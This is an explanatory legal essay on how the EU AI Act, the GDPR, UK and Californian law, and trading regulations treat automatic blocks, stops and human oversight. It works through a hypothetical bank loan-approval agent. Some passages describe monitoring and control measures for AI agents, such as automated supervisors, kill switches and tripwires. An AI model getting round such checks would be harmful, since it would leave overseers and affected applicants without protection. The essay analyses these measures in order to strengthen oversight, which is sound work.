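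The bank might object that a few lines of ordinary code reject the application before the agent does anything, so the refusal is not an output of the AI system. If that is correct, ability (d) doesn't literally extend to Rule 1's refusals. But the officer must still be able to override what the agent does with applications that pass the payroll check, and Rule 1 doesn't help her do that. Data protection law raises the separate question of whether the bank may refuse someone automatically at all.

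In *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło of Wardyński & Partners examines when the person must be able to use this power. The Act mentions both deciding not to use the system and reversing its output. If it required both, he argues, it would in effect ban every high-risk system whose outputs nobody can reverse, including many in critical infrastructure and medicine. He prefers to read the two as alternative ways to avoid harm.

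On Wojdyło's reading, the required timing of human oversight depends on whether the AI system's output is reversible. If it is, people may review decisions afterwards, and the deployer may even limit review to decisions that somebody challenges, though he adds that good practice would include checking some of the others. If the output is irreversible, a person has to know about each case before it takes effect. He imagines an AI system that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes those it judges to be cheating. A removed student cannot regain the chance to sit the exam, so a supervisor must see every proposed removal in time to prevent it.

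Loan refusals fall somewhere between these cases. The bank can offer the money later, but if the applicant with the new job needed it to complete a house purchase on Friday, an offer the following Tuesday would not undo the missed purchase. Under Wojdyło's reading, the bank could probably keep Rule 1 as an automatic block for most loans if refused applicants could get a quick answer from a person with the power to reopen the case. For urgent loans, it would do better to turn Rule 1 into a hold.

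Wojdyło reads ability (e) less strictly. He thinks its purpose may be only to let people correct a faulty system for the future, which someone could do by following general trends and stopping the system if those trends look wrong. The credit manager's weekly review and a working stop control might be enough for (e).

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" gives the provider more discretion, but it isn't clear how much. Wojdyło takes "proportionate" to refer to how closely people oversee the system, so they might check a low-risk system only at intervals. He takes "appropriate" to mean that the measures should fit the kind of system. For instance, a provider might not need to offer a way to switch the system off for a single case if anyone can easily undo the result. He warns against using either word to justify dropping an oversight ability because the system's design makes it inconvenient.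 He thinks some systems that process huge numbers of cases will have to run more slowly, which could be a problem for a bank that bought its agent to decide 200 applications an hour.

### The textual case for counting rules

Article 14 does not exclude automatic measures. Paragraph 3(a) expressly allows measures that the provider builds into the system and does not require a person to operate each one.

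The best textual support comes from the Act's preamble. Recitals, the numbered paragraphs of a preamble, help courts interpret an EU law but do not create duties of their own. Under Recital 73, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a provider should identify human oversight measures before the sale. Where appropriate, these measures should place the system under "in-built operational constraints" that it cannot override. A block that the program enforces fits this description closely, unlike an instruction in the agent's prompt. So the lawmakers evidently considered limits set in advance when they thought about human oversight.

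Paragraph 5 of Article 14 requires people to confirm every result only for remote biometric identification. Most of that paragraph would be unnecessary if Article 14 already required a person to approve each decision of every high-risk system. This is a good argument against reading Article 14 as requiring human approval everywhere, but it doesn't show that a system can do without a person who is able to step in.

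Baum and colleagues offer a more developed argument for anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets limits, inspects what the agent did and revises them. They match the demands that their theory makes on the technology with the abilities in paragraph 4:

- **Inspectability**, which lets a person read the agent's actions against the limits, corresponds to ability (a).
- **Articulability**, the system's capacity to hold the person's reasons, makes the output easier to interpret and so supports ability (c).
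- **Modifiability** promotes abilities (d) and (e), together with tripwires and hand-over triggers that call a person in.

They conclude only that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14, not that it is sufficient. Their mapping has no counterpart for ability (b), and for ability (d) it depends heavily on the triggers. Ability (d) concerns power over the case at hand, so it requires a trigger that brings somebody in before the agent finishes. Revising a limit helps only later applicants. The mapping therefore gives some support to a bank with Rule 3, but very little to one with Rule 1 alone.

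Baum and colleagues start from the premise that human oversight is a way of reducing risk while a system operates, citing Fink's legal commentary on Article 14 among other works. They also suggest that the Act may sometimes require limits set in advance. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective even for AI agents. If people who only react to an agent's actions can't oversee it effectively, the provider would have to design the agent so that someone can set its limits beforehand and revise them. A company could then breach Article 14 if it had a loan officer overseeing the agent but no preset rules.

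### The textual case against

Under recital 73, a system should have built-in constraints and also be "responsive to the human operator". The word "and" joins the two conditions in the same sentence, so a provider who relies on the recital has to accept both. An agent with a hundred unbreakable limits would meet only the first condition if the loan officer had no way to redirect it.

The Act also covers automatic fail-safes separately, in Article 15, which deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Under Recital 75, a fail-safe plan may let a system safely interrupt its own operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries, which is close to what Rule 2 does. AESIA makes the same division, covering redundancy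 and backup plans in its guide to robustness, separate from its guide to human oversight.

Pre-set rules also fit under Article 9, which requires a risk management system. The provider must reduce risks through design as far as it can and add control measures for those it cannot eliminate. A cap on an agent's spending is a natural example of such a measure, whether or not anyone oversees the agent afterwards.

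This division matters because, under Article 14(2), human oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist despite the other requirements in the same section of the Act, including Articles 9 and 15. Suppose the software company adds an automatic stop as part of its work on robustness. Human oversight then has to deal with what can still go wrong with the stop in place, such as an agent that refuses the wrong people at a normal rate. If the company counts the same stop as its human oversight, nobody is left to deal with those remaining risks.

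This argument has a limit too, because no provision says a measure can serve only one article. An automatic stop that alerts the loan officer, shows her the last 200 decisions and keeps the agent off until she restarts it would contribute to robustness and help her monitor and intervene.

The two cases conflict less than they appear to, because Article 14 distinguishes between measures and their result. Paragraph 3 allows many kinds of measure, including the built-in constraints mentioned in recital 73. Paragraph 1 requires that, as a result, people can effectively oversee the system. A provider can therefore list an automatic block among its human oversight measures and still fail Article 14 if the measures together do not enable anyone to monitor, override and stop the system.

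### The person whom the bank must assign

Even if the software company meets every requirement of Article 14, the bank could still fail to comply, because deployers have their own duties. Article 26(2) requires them to assign human oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those persons the necessary support. Rule 1 is not a natural person, so the bank cannot assign oversight to it. The bank could assign oversight to the credit manager if she has the authority to suspend the rule and enough time to review what it does.

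Wojdyło finds a gap in this provision. Read literally, Article 26(2) specifies to whom a deployer must assign oversight, but no article explicitly requires a deployer to have the system overseen. Article 26(1) only requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, and a careless provider might leave oversight out of them. A bank that wanted to run its agent on rules alone could try to exploit this gap.

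Wojdyło argues that it would be wrong to conclude that deployers are free to have no human oversight. The Act requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures, so a deployer who follows the instructions has to apply those measures. Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess how a system will affect fundamental rights and to describe how they implement human oversight, which would be an odd requirement if oversight were optional. The preamble also presents human oversight as necessary for reducing risk. Wojdyło's conclusion seems right, since otherwise software companies would have to build controls that none of their customers needed to use. It is still an interpretation, and he calls the lack of an explicit requirement an essential defect of the Act.

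### A stricter reading from Spain

AESIA's guide leaves much less room for automatic rules. AESIA admits that volume often makes it impossible for people to intervene every time, but it still usually recommends human-in-the-loop oversight for high-risk uses. It does not particularly recommend human-on-the-loop oversight, which it takes to mean correction after the action, because the effects on people's rights may be hard to reverse.

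One of AESIA's two worked examples is similar to the loan agent's case. A public authority uses an AI system to propose how much financial aid each family should receive, and AESIA says that an official must validate each amount. Under the same approach, the bank would have to hold every application for an officer's decision, and it would again need 20 loan officers to keep up with the agent. Rules 1 and 2 could still sort files or halt the agent in an emergency, but neither could replace an officer's decision.

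AESIA requires every arrangement to include a mechanism for deactivating the system immediately and a plan for continuing the work without it. It also wants the system to record both the action it proposed or carried out and the responsible person's final decision.

The guide is not legally binding, and it recommends more than the text of the Act requires. Article 14(5) makes human confirmation compulsory for one kind of system, which is hard to reconcile with a general expectation that people confirm everything. Wojdyło concludes that the Act contains no general duty of human confirmation, though a provider may find that nothing less would be effective for some systems. Still, the guide comes from a supervisory agency, so a company cannot count on officials to accept a weekly review of refusals as enough.

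### Could an automated supervisor take over part of the duty?

If people are too slow to watch an agent, a company might have a second AI system watch it for them. Remy Wehrung, a reader commenting on Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), suggests that people need not perform every oversight activity themselves. Monitoring agents could record the context of each decision and check whether a person had a real opportunity to intervene. Phiri's post is on a forum that the Commission hosts, but Wehrung's comment does not represent the Commission's view.

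Another participant, Mototsugu Shiraki, agrees that automated supervisors will play a growing part. He points out that they can verify that an oversight step took place, but can't supply the content of the person's decision, such as her reasons, if nobody recorded it at the time. A monitoring agent at the bank could verify that the loan officer opened a file and had ten minutes to read it. But if nobody recorded why she approved the loan, the agent could not determine whether she had considered it carefully.

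Wojdyło argues that machines may help the person overseeing a system, for example by bringing her relevant information, but may not replace her understanding of what the system is doing. He accepts that rules can select which cases a person examines, and mentions an alarm-classification system that passes on only alarms within set parameters. Rule 3 works the same way. This leaves open who should choose the parameters, and €25,000 is a poor choice if the purpose is to find the refusals that harm applicants most.

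His position fits Article 14 well. Ability (a) requires that people can monitor the system, and an alarm that shows the officer where to look helps her do that. His position also allows a second model to read every draft refusal and send the doubtful ones to an officer, which would probably protect applicants better than a hold based on the amount. But if that model blocked or released refusals on its own, somebody would have to oversee it too.

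### Who could settle the question

The Commission has not yet said in its guidelines on high-risk systems whether an automatic stop counts as a human oversight measure. It released a draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The draft covers only which systems are high-risk, and the Commission says in it that separate guidelines on the requirements will follow. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, from the European Office of Cyprus, lists these among the documents the Commission planned to develop during 2026. They could answer the question, but they would not bind a court. The Commission acknowledges in the draft that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

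A technical standard would have more practical effect. If a system conforms to a harmonised standard, one published for this purpose in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. The standard for Article 14 would be prEN 18229-1, whose title covers logging, transparency and human oversight. AESIA listed it as work in progress in December 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by Parliament's research service, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. For now, the software company cannot use a standard to gain a presumption that its controls satisfy Article 14.

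The standard may also be hard to write. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that inspectors can test accuracy, documentation or cybersecurity against thresholds and checklists, but cannot easily test effective human oversight this way. An inspector could quickly confirm that Rule 2 halts the agent at the chosen refusal rate, but would have to study the loan officer at work to find out whether the officer would notice that the agent was refusing the wrong people.

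## What if the automatic block is itself a decision about a person?

An automatic block can protect people from an AI system, but it can also harm the person it is applied to. If the bank forbids its agent to send payroll records outside the bank, the block restrains the agent and doesn't affect any applicant. Rule 1 stops an application, so the applicant doesn't get the loan. Under data protection law, this second block may be an automated decision about a person, which needs its own human intervention, even if the bank calls it a safeguard.

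The wording of a rule doesn't always show which kind it is. Suppose the bank forbids the agent to approve any loan without payroll records. The rule only limits the agent if those applications then go to a loan officer, but if they end in a refusal letter, the bank has also refused somebody. The bank therefore has to find out what happens to the applicant after each block. Rule 2 is less of a problem because it halts the agent for everyone at once, although a long halt could make some applicants lose a purchase.

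### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case usually known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained that the article applies only if three conditions hold together:

- There is a decision. The Court reads this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
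- The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict whether she will repay a loan.
- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.

Rule 1 almost certainly meets all three conditions. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example of such a decision. Article 22 covers ordinary software as well as AI, so the bank isn't exempt just because Rule 1 only compares two numbers. Article 22 also applies already, unlike Article 14 of the AI Act.

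The agent's own refusals raise the same problem. Rule 3 sends only loans above €25,000 to the officer, so when the agent turns down someone who asked for €3,000, no person takes part in that decision either.

Although Article 22 grants a right, the CJEU treats it as a prohibition, which a company can infringe even if nobody complains. The bank may decide automatically only if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

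The contract exception seems the most natural one for a lender, but it applies only if the automatic decision is "necessary" for the contract, which is a strict test. If 2 percent of applications show a mismatch, Rule 1 rejects four people an hour, and a loan officer could read all four files in 24 minutes. The bank would therefore find it hard to argue that it has to reject them automatically. It has a better argument for the agent's other decisions, because there are far too many for its officers to review. The European Commission has proposed relaxing the exception so that it would apply even where a person could have made the decision. The EDPB (2026), the board of the EU's data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopted a joint opinion on the proposal in February 2026.

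Consent does not easily solve this problem either, because an applicant who must agree to the possibility of automated refusal or go without a loan has little choice.

Even when an exception applies, the bank has to offer safeguards, including at least the applicant's right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 also restricts decisions based on sensitive data, such as data on health or trade union membership. Payroll records can contain both, as sick pay and union dues, so the bank should make sure that Rule 1 uses only the income figure.

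Under Article 22, it therefore matters when a person gets involved. If an officer takes a real part in a refusal before it takes effect, the refusal isn't solely automated and the prohibition doesn't apply. If she gets involved only when a refused applicant asks, the refusal was automated and the bank still needs one of the exceptions. A credit manager who reads a sample of old refusals every Friday plays neither role for the applicant with the new job, though her reading may help next week's applicants.

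### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies lenders and other businesses with scores predicting, for example, whether a person will repay a loan. A woman whom the CJEU calls OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but refused to name the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed. The court in Wiesbaden then asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

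The CJEU held that a credit score is itself a decision about a person if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses how much the ruling depends on this finding. A score that lenders gave little weight would presumably not be a decision.

The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind its scores to the applicant. She would have a right to an explanation only from the bank, which couldn't give one because it generally doesn't know that logic.

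The judgment makes it risky to turn a block into a recommendation and change nothing else. For example, Rule 1 could stop rejecting applicants and instead attach the note "mismatch, refuse" to the file, with a loan officer then signing the letter. If officers refused nearly everyone with that note, a court might well conclude that the note was the decision. The Hamburg data protection commissioner quickly compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for people, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg* (2023).

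This is uncertain for two reasons. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, while the bank controls both the note and the officer and could explain both, so the gap that worried the CJEU is smaller. A high refusal rate may also arise because most people whose figures don't match really did overstate their income. The CJEU did not examine how carefully the lenders' employees read the files, a question that came up in Amsterdam.

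### Uber, Ola and the symbolic review

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers whom it accused of fraud, so they could no longer earn money through its app. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on their case on 4 April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and never heard their side. The drivers wanted to know what data and reasoning Uber had used, and their right to that information depended largely on whether the deactivations were solely automated decisions.

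Uber answered that people had made the decisions. It said that members of a risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after a signal of possible fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, which summarises the case at first instance, adds that two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone. As described, this is a better safeguard than the bank's Rule 3, which needs only one officer.

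The court found that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber gave no examples or figures to show that the team had contacted drivers after a first warning and a temporary block, and that what the drivers said had then determined what happened to their accounts. The court therefore found that Uber had based the deactivations solely on automated processing, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court also refused to let Uber rely on trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. Uber still failed to provide enough information, and in October 2023 a court in Amsterdam ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's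 *Netherlands* (2023).

Uber lost partly because it couldn't show that the two people in Kraków had made a real decision. The court did not rule out that two people in their position could make one. A company that places a person after an automatic trigger should therefore expect to have to prove that the person made a difference. The bank would need more than the officer's job description and a list of her clicks.

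The ruling against Ola, a rival of Uber, came on the same day but did not concern deactivation. In 2021 a lower court had ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021). On appeal, the drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola allocated trips, according to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling. The Court of Appeal ordered Ola to explain how it used the score and the profile.

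The problem extends beyond outright blocks. A rule that gives fewer trips to drivers with a high fraud score doesn't block anyone, but it may still cost those drivers enough money to count as a significant effect. A bank rule that moves certain applicants to the back of a long queue could also have a significant effect. In an ongoing Dutch collective claim, WIE International alleges that Uber also violates Article 22 by automatically setting pay and allocating trips.

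### Tests for real involvement

"Symbolic" describes what a reviewer must not be. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) describes in more detail what she needs. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions to assess themselves and warns that it is not a formal test of compliance, so a bank could tick every box and still break the law. But it is specific enough to apply to the loan officer:

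- **Authority.** Her job description states that she may override the system. She can also halt the whole system if she suspects a wider fault, without fear of reprisals (the EDPS calls this "stop-the-line" authority).
- **Time.** She has a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while she reviews.
- **Information.** For each decision, she sees the reasoning in plain language and how confident the system is.
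- **A second opinion.** More than one person independently checks decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, and there is a procedure for settling disagreements.
- **Records.** The bank logs and analyses every override, and documents how often its reviewers disagree with one another.

The EDPS also wants organisations to test periodically how reviewers decide without the system's help. It warns that a system that often needs people to step in has a design fault and should not go into production until the risks are under control. That warning applies to the bank's rules as much as to its agent. If officers had to reopen a third of Rule 1's refusals, the bank should repair or drop the rule rather than hire more officers to correct its mistakes.

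The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) notes that a reviewer who disagrees with the system may have to justify herself at greater length than one who agrees, an imbalance that a checklist can miss. When many cases are waiting, this can gradually turn the system's recommendation into the decision. An officer who can confirm a refusal with one click but must write half a page to reverse it has the authority that the EDPS asks for and a good reason not to use it.

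#### The United Kingdom

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes this as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data (Slaughter and May, *New ICO guidance on ADM*). In most other cases, a British bank could keep Rule 1 if it told applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

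The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The same words appear in the UK's separate rules for law enforcement, under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, this means that human involvement in employers' decisions has to be active and genuine. A person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome.

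The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published revised draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), including *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, on 31 March 2026. Hogan Lovells (2026) expected a final version that summer. The ICO's accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

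#### California

The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Someone who has that authority but never looks at the file therefore does not count as involved.

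A new California law, Senate Bill 947, applies a similar idea to dismissals. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The official text (Chapter 859 of the Statutes of 2026), reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision from the underlying data or from other evidence, such as personnel files, examples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the person can't do so, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output for the decision.

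Corroboration requires the reviewer to find support for the output, not just approve it. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that flags an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer opens the employee's file and finds that he was on protected leave, the employer can't use the flag to dismiss him. As with the bank's applicant with the new job, the recorded figures are correct but don't support the system's conclusion.

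Once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the law also requires the employer to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Employers will probably argue about the word "primarily", which the law does not define, as National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out.

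The law has two gaps that matter for pre-set rules. It covers processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, so a simple rule such as "dismiss anyone who is late five times" may fall outside it. It also excludes firewalls and tools that control access to computer systems, which are typical of the blocks that protect an organisation. An employer could presumably let such a tool lock an employee's account immediately, but would need a person to corroborate the evidence before using a covered system's output to dismiss the employee.

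The law is narrower than the version Newsom vetoed in 2025. The earlier bill also covered hiring and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). Newsom objected in part that the privacy agency's regulations would already cover some of the same issues (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025).

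### The rule's author and the routine approver

The credit manager who wrote Rule 1 is responsible for the refusals it produces, since the software only carries out her decision. But writing the rule does not count as human involvement in each refusal under Article 22. Somebody has written or commissioned every automated procedure, so if that were enough, no decision would ever be solely automated and the article would prohibit nothing. The UK's wording leads to the same result, because a person who wrote a rule last spring did not take part "in the taking of the decision" about someone who applied today.

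The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) accepts that human judgement can enter at the design stage or in later audits, and that this can help align a system with the law and social values. But a rule improved in this way still decides cases automatically. The credit manager can oversee the agent in the anticipatory sense, by shaping how the process works in general, and still leave the bank in breach of Article 22, which concerns who decided this applicant's case.

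The loan officer is in a better position under Rule 3, because the agent's output on a large loan can't take effect without her. Whether her review counts depends on what she does with the file. The table applies each test to the credit manager and to an officer who routinely confirms the agent's proposed refusals. California's two tests are included only for comparison.

| Test | Credit manager who wrote Rule 1 | Officer who confirms refusals by routine |
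|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR, on the Amsterdam court's approach | Not involved in the individual case | Probably symbolic, unless the bank can show that reviews changed outcomes |
| EDPS checklist | Does not review the output | Has the authority, but possibly not the time or the information |
| UK: meaningful involvement in taking the decision | Acted before there was a case to decide | Could change the outcome, but her involvement is hardly active |
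| California's privacy regulations | Never analyses the output | Fails if she looks at nothing beyond the recommendation |
| SB 947 | Corroborates nothing | Fails if she does not check the output against other evidence |

A high rate of agreement doesn't by itself prove that the review is merely routine, as DLA Piper notes about systems with almost no overrides. The bank would have a much stronger case than Uber had if it could show what the officer looked at, which applicants she telephoned and why she reversed the few refusals she did.

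### The case for the fixed rule

One can accept this reading of the law and still think the law has the wrong priorities. Rule 1 treats two applicants with the same figures the same way at any time of day, which two loan officers might not do. Dislike of an applicant's accent or address can't affect how a fixed rule is applied. The bank can test the rule on last year's applications before using it to refuse anyone. It can also tell a refused applicant exactly why she was refused, so that she can send in her new contract, whereas OQ never learned which factors had lowered her score.

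The evidence that people improve decisions isn't strong enough to dismiss this argument. The EDPS itself concedes that adding a person is not enough to ensure better outcomes. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews quotes the researcher Johannes Walter, who complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. Walter warns of both automation bias and the opposite fault, in which reviewers distrust a correct recommendation.

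But consistency is only valuable if the rule is based on the right facts, and Rule 1 can't distinguish a new job from a false salary. Its mistakes also keep falling on the same kinds of people, such as those who change jobs often or have just returned from parental leave. A tired officer's mistakes would probably be more scattered. However, a consistent pattern is easier to find and correct, as long as somebody checks for it.

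Article 22 makes no exception for rules that are transparent or usually right. The argument fits the UK's approach better, since Parliament accepted automated decisions in most cases as long as people can challenge them. It is also a much stronger objection to requiring a person to review every application than to giving refused applicants a right to reach a person, because with such a right the rule would still decide every undisputed case.

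## How do other rules combine automatic limits with human control?

Stock markets, factories and armed forces used machines that act faster than people long before banks could buy loan agents. In most of these fields, the law requires both automatic limits and human control, and a company can't meet one duty by meeting the other. The main exception is some of the rules on weapons, which treat a limit that a commander sets beforehand as a way of exercising control.

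The regimes differ on whether a pre-set limit counts as human control or is a separate duty, who may lift the limit, and whether a person must watch the system while it runs.

### EU trading rules: limits, a kill switch and two sets of watchers

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides details of an order to buy or sell, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out how investment firms that trade this way must organise themselves. It requires several automatic and human controls, on the principle that different types of risk need different controls, and has no single article on human oversight.

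Before an order leaves the firm, software has to check it against limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages the firm sends to the market. In the terms used here, these limits are blocks. The firm also needs a "throttle", an automatic stop that counts how often a trading strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

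The firm also needs a manual control. The European Commission calls it "kill functionality" and defines it as the ability to immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders, on every market the firm is connected to. It can't reverse completed trades, just as the manual stop at the bank can't recall a refusal letter. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, so that it can cancel the faulty orders and leave the rest. Compliance staff must have direct access to this control or be able at all times to contact someone who does.

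While the firm is sending orders, each algorithm must also be monitored in real time by the trader in charge of it and by risk staff who do not report to that trader and can challenge her. Software must alert them within five seconds of a relevant event, and the firm must then act as soon as possible, if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. Supervisors and trading venues must be able to reach these staff at any time.

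This last duty would be pointless if blocks counted as monitoring, because every firm that has to monitor its algorithms already has to have blocks. The two also have different functions, as the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA (2026), explained in a supervisory briefing in February 2026. A block stops an individual order. A monitoring alert, according to ESMA, can lead staff to stop using an algorithm for one client, for one market or altogether, or to cancel all orders with the kill functionality. ESMA also wants the blocks to send alerts to the people who monitor the algorithms. Forty orders blocked in a minute may each be harmless, but together they suggest that something is wrong with the algorithm.

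ESMA doesn't consider the head of a trading desk independent of its traders, and it says an IT department lacks the powers and tools to challenge them. By that standard, the bank could not leave the review of Rule 1 to the credit manager who wrote it. The law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* describes ESMA's briefing as non-binding but advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

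The regulation does treat setting a limit as a human act. Before a firm deploys an algorithm, it must set limits on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of venues it uses. A person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment. The firm must record who made and who approved each later change to the software, and it must review its algorithms and controls every year. This is close to anticipatory oversight, but the firm must also have people monitoring its trading in real time, however well it documents the limits.

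These rules matter for AI because Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply to AI-based algorithmic trading, which, ESMA points out, is not currently a high-risk use under the Act. Some firms already use deep learning and generative AI to produce trading signals, and conventional trading software then acts on those signals, often with no human intervention. ESMA expects these firms to consider the risks of such signals when they design their blocks. In the EU, the requirements for human control over AI trading systems therefore come mostly from trading law, which is more specific than Article 14 about who must monitor the system and how soon an alert must reach them.

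### Who may lift a block

ESMA distinguishes two kinds of block that a trader might meet if her order exceeds the firm's maximum but she is sure it is right.

A "soft block" warns a trader that an order is approaching a limit. ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks but doesn't require them, and suggests that traders should have to take an active step to get past one, such as entering the order again. A soft block that requires this step is a hold, except that the trader who wanted the order decides whether it goes ahead.

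A "hard block" is mandatory. A trader may not lift it, even with someone else's consent, without a thorough review of the limit, and any change to the limit must involve the risk management and compliance functions. The trader also may not get round the block by splitting the order into smaller pieces. ESMA doesn't regard a block as hard if the trading desk can override it.

The regulation lets a firm send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the procedure, and a designated individual has to authorise it. This exception appears to let a single order past the limit without a review of the limit itself, which would make it a little more generous than ESMA's account of hard blocks. But ESMA also mentions the exception and expects firms to write down how they will use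 it. The exception is probably defensible as long as the trader isn't the person who grants it.

The trader is kept out of the decision because someone who has typed one zero too many is usually confident about the order. If she could lift the block, it would fail exactly when the firm needs it.

Copying this arrangement for every rule at the bank would be a mistake. A rule that nobody at the desk may lift works well for limiting what the agent may do to others, such as a ban on sending payroll records outside the bank, but it suits Rule 1 badly. A trading firm that blocks a good order mainly hurts itself and its client, who lose a trade, whereas an honest applicant blocked by Rule 1 goes without a loan. The loan officer is the person best placed to notice that error. Article 14 of the AI Act also requires that somebody can disregard or reverse the AI system's output in any particular situation,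 and data protection law gives applicants a right to human intervention after an automated refusal.

### The US rule, under which a watchful person is not enough

The corresponding US rule is Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). People in the industry call it the market access rule because it applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system. Its text, *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires controls that reject orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds, orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The rule is still in the current Code.

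The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) requires automated controls that act before a trade and count orders when the broker sends them, because losses can build up very quickly in electronic markets. It rejects a commenter's proposal to count only orders that had led to trades and to block further orders only once those trades had exceeded the limit. A broker may discount orders that are unlikely to lead to a trade, but only on the basis of a reasonable model whose accuracy it keeps checking.

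A broker can have an experienced employee check orders in place of automated controls only if no electronic system is involved before the trade happens, according to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). The staff give the example of a floor broker who receives an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it by hand. If anyone enters the order into an electronic trading system, the broker needs automated controls from that point. These answers are the staff's views and do not bind the SEC.

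In the dispute over Article 14, a company asks whether software can take the place of a person. The SEC's staff refused the opposite request, to let a person take the place of software, because there is so little time to intervene. Nobody can read an order, think about it and reject it in the fraction of a second before an exchange matches it, so a person cannot block orders in this setting.

People still have to set and review the automatic limits. The staff say that choosing a dollar threshold requires "reasonable business judgment", and that the broker must be ready to show why it chose that amount, how the amount limits its exposure and how it checks that the amount is still appropriate. A bank asked the same questions about Rule 3 might find it awkward to explain why €25,000 is the right amount.

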